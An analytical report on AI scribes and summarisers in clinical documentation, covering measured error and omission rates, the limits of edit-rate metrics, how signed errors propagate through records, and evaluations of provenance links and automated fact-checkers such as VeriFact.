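Bodanki and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York studied a summarising tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their August 2026 preprint. The researchers surveyed users and, separately, had an AI detector break each summary into small factual statements and look for unsupported ones. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary.

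Physicians in the Stanford pilot reported fabrications in only two of 100 summaries. The tools, hospitals and definitions of an error differ between the two studies, so the gap doesn't measure how much physicians miss. It does show that findings about similar software can differ widely when users report the errors in one study and a machine searches for them in the other.

The detector could also be wrong. Its developers compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the 295 statements in five summaries, and the verdicts differed on about nine. If all nine were false alarms and the same pattern held elsewhere, the rate would fall from about 12% to 9%. Five summaries are too few to be confident about that, and they may not have included the kinds of record that confuse the detector.

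On average, the tool used 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Yesil Science concludes that it ignored more than 94% of the record. This is true of the number of notes, but the tool may have missed less of the information, because hospital notes repeat one another and a few recent ones may contain most of what matters. Those notes may also leave out an old letter that explains an allergy. A reviewer can't tell whether the tool missed something important without knowing which notes it read.

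When the tool generated a summary twice, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. A doctor who has checked one version therefore needs to check any new version the tool produces.

Of the surveyed clinicians, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science presents the second figure as a sign of mistrust. If the detector is even roughly right, it is more worrying that nearly half of the clinicians felt comfortable with little checking.

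### What an edit rate measures

Record systems can log how much of a draft a doctor changes, and hospitals like this measure because it takes up no one's time. At Davis, the scribe's vendor calculated it by dividing the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the number of words in the final note. Technical problems limited the results to 960 notes. The median change was 9.0%, and physicians signed 143 of the notes (14.9%) without changing a word.

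The percentage changed has little to do with how important a correction is. If a doctor restores the missing "no" before "chest pain" in a 300-word note, she changes 0.3% of it. If she cuts a wordy but accurate draft from 400 words to 200, the log records a 100% change, because it divides the 200 deleted words by the 200 that remain, even though the model wrote every remaining word.

Ear, nose and throat specialists reported no errors in the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with edit data. Family doctors reported problems in at least a quarter of their drafts and changed a median of 8.3% of the words. The rated notes and the notes with edit data may not have been the same, and there were only three ear, nose and throat specialists, but the kinds of error in the survey are very unlikely to explain their heavy editing. They may have preferred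 a different layout.

A low edit rate is just as ambiguous. A doctor who changes nothing may have read a good draft carefully or signed a bad one unread. At Davis, individual physicians' average changes ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The physician at 1.9% could be the least careful in the group or the one whose speaking style suits the scribe best. The lighter editing of LLM summaries in the New York experiment by Small and colleagues could likewise reflect better drafts or less careful reading.

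If the 143 unedited notes had problems as often as the drafts that physicians rated (32%), about 46 of them would have entered the record with a flaw that a physician would have reported if asked. The real number is probably lower, because doctors are more likely to leave a good draft alone. To find out, the hospital would have to compare a sample of unedited notes with the recordings before the recordings are deleted.

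Taylor and colleagues plan to study whether the vendor's measure is related to physicians' ratings. They also suggest tracking over time the share of notes that doctors leave unedited or edit heavily, which is a more sensible use of the log than judging a single month. If the share of unedited notes doubled while the software stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be that doctors were checking less.

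### The Dartmouth study of replies to patients

The Dartmouth news release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 conversations on a patient portal that uses AI to draft doctors' replies. According to the release, physicians may spend more time editing these drafts than they would writing replies themselves. The paper does not describe evidence from everyday use, although the release makes it sound as if it does.

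*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) uses 146,000 replies, all written by clinicians. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 of the conversations and drew their test sets from the rest. The models drafted their replies afterwards, and no doctor edited or sent any of them, because the hospital network's policy ruled out using the models for live messages. The commercial models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted replies only to 100 partly synthetic messages.

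The researchers estimated editing by comparing each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. A smaller language model matched the content of the two texts. Let M be the amount of content that matches, D the content of the draft that the clinician would have to delete, and A the content that she would have to add. The score is

F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

The two best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which the paper interprets as a reduction of 25% to 26% in clinicians' edits. That reduction is relative to a draft with no usable sentences. Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician wants five, and two of the draft's sentences match. She has to delete eight and add three, which makes 11 edits, and F1 is 4/15, or about 0.27. If none of the draft had been usable, she would have deleted ten sentences and written five, which makes 15 edits, so the draft saves 27%. Starting from an empty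 page would take only five edits, although deleting a sentence is quicker than composing one.

The researchers didn't time anyone, so the study doesn't show that drafts save a quarter of a doctor's effort or that they add time. It also leaves out the time a doctor needs to read a draft and check it against the chart. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. He guesses that the benefit is substantial only when a doctor edits less than 30% of a draft.

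A draft can score low without being wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24, about the same as the best models. Doctors differ so much in what they tell patients that a good reply may need rewriting before a colleague would send it. This is another reason to be careful with edit logs, which record a change of preference the same way as a correction to a dangerous mistake.

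The more useful finding for a reviewer is that small open models without special prompting or training asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, whereas clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, and clinicians did so in 34% of replies. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft said that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who compared that draft with the woman's message would find no false statement. The reviewer has to think of the question herself, just as she would without a draft, and a confident answer on the screen gives her less reason to do so.

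### How buyers weigh accuracy

Individual doctors seldom choose the software whose drafts they check. Ontario's auditor general examined a public purchasing process for AI scribes that involved 20 vendors and two simulated visits. Two visits can expose a product that makes serious errors but are too few to show that a product is reliable. If errors in the two notes are independent, a scribe with errors in 30% of its notes has a 49% chance (0.7²) of producing two error-free notes. About ten of 20 such scribes would therefore show no errors in the test.

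The auditor general also looked at how much weight buyers gave to accuracy, which can matter as much as the accuracy test itself. In a hypothetical scoring scheme where accuracy counts for 10 points out of 100, a scribe that earns none of them can still beat a fully accurate competitor by scoring 11 points higher on price, security and technical support. Doctors then have to find the errors that the buyer treated as unimportant, and the price is unlikely to include their reviewing time.

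### How a signed error spreads

In August 2026, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England reported a case in which "null demyelination", meaning that there was none, became "demyelination" in the record. Demyelination is the loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibres and is typical of multiple sclerosis. Once a clinician signs such a note, the error can spread in a few ordinary steps.

1. The signed note becomes part of the record, and other clinicians reasonably assume that its author checked it.
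2. At the next visit, a doctor copies the medical history into a new note. Small and colleagues list unedited copying of this kind among the habits that already make notes worse.
3. A referral letter takes the history from the new note, so the error reaches another hospital.
4. An LLM that summarises the record finds "demyelination" in several documents and includes it in a draft.
5. The doctor who reviews the draft looks for support, finds three documents that agree, and signs.

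The last doctor has done what a reviewer should do, and the summary is faithful to its sources. But all three documents depend on one faulty note, even though they look like independent confirmation. She could find the error only by tracing the statement to where it first appeared and comparing that with the scan report. MedAgentBrief worked from physicians' notes, so a tool like it would pass on any error that a scribe had introduced and a physician had signed.

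Copies also make an error hard to remove. If the doctor at each visit has a 10% chance of noticing it, the chance that nobody has noticed after five visits is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A doctor who does notice will probably correct only the note in front of her, leaving the older notes and the letter to the other hospital unchanged. The next AI summary then has conflicting sources, most of them wrong.

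Doctors copied each other's mistakes long before LLMs existed. AI scribes could make the problem worse by adding errors that no human author would have made. Summarising tools could make it worse by repeating old text faster and in new wording, which is harder to recognise as a copy than a phrase repeated word for word. None of these pilots followed errors into later notes, so the size of the effect is unknown.

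Patients are well placed to stop an error from being passed on. A woman who has never had multiple sclerosis will probably question a letter that implies she has, although she may miss the implication if the letter only mentions "demyelination". She is much less likely to notice that a letter omits a blood result she never knew about. Patients also usually see a note after the doctor has signed it, so correcting it means amending the record.

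### What the signature requires

Official guidance, such as the NHS England and Australian documents on scribes, generally holds the clinician responsible. NHS England also asks for a clinical safety officer to identify risks and for a data protection assessment, as Blease and colleagues note. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario requires doctors to keep accurate and complete records, and this duty applies equally to notes drafted by a scribe and notes typed by the doctor.

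Medicare's rules for hospitals in the United States require the person responsible for a service to authenticate the entry in the record, typically with an electronic signature. Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI scribes count as medical devices under US rules. Subramanian and Rosner observe that, without a standard framework for evaluating AI summaries, responsibility falls on individual health systems. In practice, much of that responsibility passes to the person who signs the entry.

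A signature shows that a clinician accepted the note, but not whether she read it or compared it with anything. The pilots at Stanford and Davis collected physicians' opinions and editing data, and the Stanford pilot also measured time spent, but none of these shows whether a physician consulted the source before signing. Without such evidence, a health system usually learns that a check failed only when a patient or another doctor finds the error.

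Hospitals could learn somewhat more from logs they already keep. A doctor who signs a 400-word note eight seconds after opening it can't have read it properly, but one who keeps it open for two minutes may have checked every sentence or been doing something else. A log of whether she opened the transcript, and which parts she looked at, would be better evidence of checking, provided the software makes the transcript easy to reach.

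## Tests of tools that help a reviewer check the source

Opening the transcript helps a doctor only if she can find the right passage in it. A provenance link takes her from a statement in the draft to the passage that supposedly supports it. An automated checker labels the statement as supported or not. Researchers have measured how much clinicians like provenance links and how often checkers' labels match clinicians' judgments, but it is still unknown whether either tool helps a reviewer catch more errors.

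### Links from a sentence to its source

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a screen with a summary of the patient's records on the left. When the reader clicks a sentence, the original note opens on the right, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. An ordinary citation would only name the note, and the reader would have to search it for the sentence.

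Forty-six medical students, residents and fully trained doctors tried the interface in half-hour video calls between November 2023 and January 2024. They read summaries of two invented charts, one about an ankle injury and one covering several years of outpatient care, and chose which sentences to inspect. They then gave the interface an average score of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

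The researchers didn't measure how long checking took or whether anyone found an error, and they say the study can't show whether the links improve error detection. All three hold equity in the company that developed the interface. One participant said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary". More trust helps only if readers trust sound sentences more than faulty ones, and nobody tested whether they do.

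Participants liked being able to check just the statements that seemed important or unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it can miss errors that look ordinary, such as a halved paracetamol dose, because the reader has no reason to check them.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* provides a little evidence on performance. It describes summaries of heart failure patients' records that link key details to their sources. In a pilot, physicians who relied on the summaries often finished chart-review tasks faster, with no loss of accuracy. The pilot tested the summaries and links together, so it doesn't show what the links contributed.

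### When the linked passage doesn't support the sentence

The click-to-inspect software finds a link by comparing sentences. A small language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For a summary sentence with embedding a and a source sentence with embedding b, the similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

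where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. The software links to the highest-scoring sentence in the note and classes the match as "verified" if the score is at least 0.70. The researchers chose that threshold by looking at matches, without formally validating it.

A line in the record can resemble a statement in the summary without supporting it. In the flawed summary of the breathless woman, three links could easily lead to these lines of her record.

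| Statement in the summary | Line that a link could open | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| She had a past pulmonary embolism | Brother had a pulmonary embolism at 50 | Wrong person |
| She takes amlodipine | Stopped amlodipine in January | Drug already stopped |
| The team diagnosed heart failure | Possible heart failure | Only a suspicion |

Each line is real and shares its main term with the statement. A reader who clicks and reads the whole line will see the problem, but one who only glances at the highlighted words may take them as confirmation. Parambath and colleagues do not report how often links are misleading.

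A link to a passage that supports the statement can still mislead, because the interface shows only one sentence from one note. If a note from last year says that a patient takes amlodipine, the link to it looks correct, but the reviewer doesn't see the later note recording that the drug was stopped. Links also don't reveal what the summary leaves out, such as a penicillin allergy, because there is no sentence to click.

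### Checking a draft claim by claim

An automated checker also has to judge whether the passage supports the statement. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for hospital course summaries that uses Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, and works in three steps.

1. Split the draft. The LLM rewrites the summary as short claims with one fact each, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
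2. Retrieve evidence. The software has already split the patient's notes into short facts in the same way. It searches them for each claim, by meaning and by shared words, and keeps up to 50 of the most relevant.
3. Label the claim. The LLM reads the claim beside those facts and chooses "supported", "not supported" (contradicted, or only partly supported) or "not addressed" (not found in the record). It also gives a reason.

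In the researchers' example, an LLM summarised the admission of a 77-year-old man with infected bile ducts. The checker labelled 27 of the summary's 30 claims supported, two not supported and one not addressed. The summary gave septic shock as the reason for the breathing tube, but according to the nursing notes he was intubated for a procedure. A similarity link might well have led to one of those notes and left the reader to spot the difference. The checker labelled the claim that he arrived vomiting "not addressed" because the facts it retrieved didn't mention it.

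Each step can go wrong. In the first, the LLM can match a finding to the wrong test. From a sentence that listed several tests and several findings, it extracted the claim that an ultrasound scan of the heart showed no infection around the eye. In the second step, a search can miss the one relevant line, so a true claim looks unsupported. The software's agreement with clinicians rose as it retrieved more facts and was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed.

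In the third step, the LLM often labeled claims "not supported" that clinicians had labeled "not addressed". The difference matters because a doctor should correct a claim that the record contradicts, but may want to keep one that the patient told her in person. Summaries written by doctors contain many such details. Even with the two negative labels merged, the checker's labels matched the clinicians' on only 79.2% of claims from those summaries. A doctor who improves a draft by adding facts learned at the bedside may therefore get more false alarms.

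### What 93.2% agreement means

*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the dataset that accompanies the published study, provides the reference labels for testing the checker. It contains 13,070 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. A doctor and the LLM each summarised every stay. Three clinicians labelled each statement against the patient's notes, and the majority label became the reference. If all three chose different labels, two more clinicians judged the statement, and a third joined them to settle any disagreement.

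Labelling the slightly larger set in the 2025 preprint took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that rate, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 claims, which helps explain why hospitals want software to do it.

The best version of VeriFact agreed with the reference on 93.2% of statements in the LLM's summaries (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%), according to Fox and colleagues, who cite the published study. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* compares this with 88.5%, the highest agreement between clinicians, and concludes that the checker is more consistent than human reviewers.

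That comparison favours the checker, because its labels were compared with a majority vote and each clinician's labels with those of another fallible clinician. Suppose there are only two labels and each clinician independently picks the right one with probability p. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.885

which gives p ≈ 0.94. A fourth clinician of the same ability would agree with the majority of three about 93% of the time, almost exactly the checker's score.

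The 88.5% is also for short claims, on which the preprint's checker scored 88.8%. Its best score, 92.7%, was for whole sentences, on which clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time. By the same calculation, a single clinician would agree with the majority on about 90% of sentences. The checker, a 2024 model that anyone can download, therefore seems roughly as reliable as one clinician, slightly worse on claims and slightly better on sentences.

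A bigger problem for a reviewer is that agreement doesn't measure what share of errors a program catches. If nine in ten statements are supported, as in the example of the man with infected bile ducts, a program that labels every statement "supported" scores 90% agreement and catches no errors.

The reference labels may also miss some errors. When at least one clinician called a claim in an LLM summary "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed on only 34.0% of labels. A two-to-one split gives one agreeing pair out of three, or 33%, so typically one clinician probably disagreed with the other two. A clinician who alone chose "not supported" may have been too strict, but she may also have been the only one to find the contradicting line in a long record. In that case, the majority vote labelled an error "supported".

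VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it will find support for a signed mistake like the false "demyelination".

### When the checker shares the draft's errors

The same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims, with different instructions for each task. A second look by the same model can catch a slip, but it's less likely to catch an error that comes from the model's training, such as a habit of treating "possible heart failure" as a diagnosis. The released dataset now also includes labels from Gemma and Qwen models, so researchers can test whether a different model catches errors that Llama misses in its own summaries.

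Some systems tie the two even more closely. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, describe software that drafts a summary, flags weakly supported sentences and rewrites them. One of its signals is the model's attention, the weights that control how much each earlier word influences the next one. The software calculates

attention to the source / (attention to the source + attention to the draft so far)

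and treats a low share as a sign that the model isn't relying on the source. This could help with an invented X-ray. But a model can attend closely to the line about the brother's embolism and still give the embolism to his sister. The software also asks a language model whether the source supports each sentence, which could catch that error if the model doesn't repeat it.

A rule-based checker can avoid sharing the habits of the LLM that wrote the summary. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) built a checker that uses no LLM to reach its verdicts. It breaks the summary and the record into short statements, then compares them with tests for negation, logical implication, timing, numbers and similar wording. The same input always produces the same verdict.

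On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the checker had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. If these figures describe the statements it approved, as they presumably do, about 11% of approved statements were not supported, and the checker failed to approve about 18% of supported statements. A true statement in unfamiliar wording can fail a rule-based test even though any reader would accept it.

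### Why omissions are harder to find

A checker that starts by splitting the draft into claims can test whether the source supports each one, but not whether the draft leaves out something important. It can approve every claim in a summary that omits a penicillin allergy. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician who received an AI-written discharge summary that listed the new medicines without the reasons for them. The summary also left out the reason for an anticonvulsant's dose and whether the patient had had a seizure, though all the claims it did make could be true.

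In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion to their audit of scribes, Fox and colleagues tested whether LLMs can find omissions when asked. They needed notes that were missing a known fact. Clinicians' notes from public datasets couldn't serve as a complete standard, because all 98 they audited differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. The researchers therefore listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note to include them, and made a copy with a single error. Of the 500 copies, 298 had a fact removed and 202 had one added or altered.

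Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

The researchers tried eight ways of asking a GPT-family model to review the notes, without letting it reason at length. They measured how often the model scored a flawed note below the intact version of the same note, where 0.5 is chance. The rates were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

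A hospital checking a note has no complete version to compare it with. On single notes, the best of the eight designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling the model to check for completeness, asking it eight times or letting software rewrite the instructions mostly changed how many notes it flagged, and did little to help it distinguish incomplete notes from complete ones. A Gemini model did better on single notes, but it too was much worse at detecting omissions than additions.

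The researchers' explanation is that a false sentence gives the model something to look up, whereas "Is anything missing?" doesn't. Their remedy is to list the facts in the transcript first and then ask, for each one, whether the note contains it. They tried this in two forms:

- in separate steps, where the model lists the facts without seeing the note, another step grades their importance, and the software flags the note if a critical fact is absent;
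- in one long prompt, with room for the model to reason before giving a score.

They also ran the methods on 261 real scribe notes from their audit. The audit's review panel had verified an omission in 87 of these and no error in the other 174.

| Method | Test notes with an omission flagged | Complete test notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Other real notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
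| Best ordinary prompt | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| List and check, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| List and check, one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| One prompt, threshold reset for real notes | — | — | 32.2% | 5.2% |

On real notes, the software's original thresholds produced far too many flags, though some of these apparent false alarms may be genuine omissions that the strict panel did not count. Resetting the threshold helped, but the software still missed most omissions in the test notes. If 154 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the rate found in the audit, the software with the reset threshold would flag about 50 of them, along with 44 notes that had no omission. Roughly half the flags would be useful, and 104 notes with an omission would not be flagged.

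When the single prompt flags a note, it gives only a score, so the doctor has to reread the whole note to find out what is missing. The separate steps name the missing fact. They flagged 45 real notes with an omission, and in 34 of those they named the omission the panel had verified. They cost about ten times as much, at $0.45 a note compared with $0.046.

Neither method reliably detects when a fact is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note, such as an allergy recorded only under family history. Among 57 test notes of this kind, the method with separate steps flagged none and the single-prompt method flagged four. The researchers suggest checking each section of the note separately.

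The separate steps are also worse than ordinary prompts at ranking notes with added or altered facts below the same notes without those changes, because an invented X-ray, for example, doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital that used the separate steps would need a second checker for fabrications.

### Whether the tools help a reviewer

The main advantage of a checker is that it shows a busy doctor where to look. In the summary of the man with infected bile ducts, she would check three flagged claims instead of all 30, which at 2.4 minutes each would take about seven minutes instead of 72. But some of the 27 claims she skips may be wrong, as some of the unflagged entries in the CIViC database were.

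The word "supported" may also make her less careful, because it gives her a reason to skip checking the sentence. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use generative AI for documentation, reports an average verification rate of 70%. Clinicians who trusted the tools more checked less completely, and those who had seen errors checked more completely. The survey can't show that trust caused the difference, and it didn't test labels. When the breast-screening readers could see the AI's prompts, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed.

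A PubMed search in October 2026 found no trial comparing reviewers' detection rates with and without provenance links or an automated checker. The search could have missed one, but a month earlier Parambath and colleagues also listed comparative studies as work still to be done.

Without a trial, the best anyone can do is work out what would have to be true for a checker to help. Let t be the share of errors that the tool flags, a the share of flagged errors that the doctor corrects, and u the share of unflagged errors that she catches herself. Her overall detection rate is

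t × a + (1 − t) × u

Suppose the tool flags a quarter of omissions, about the share that the separate steps flagged on the test notes, and the reviewer corrects 90% of those. If she still catches a third of the unflagged omissions, like the physicians who answered patients' messages, her overall rate rises from 33% to about 48%. If the tool makes her relax and she catches only 10% of the unflagged omissions, her overall rate falls to 30%. She does better with the tool than without it only if she catches more than about 14% of the omissions it doesn't flag. A trial would therefore need to plant both errors that the tool flags and errors that it misses, and report the detection rate for each.
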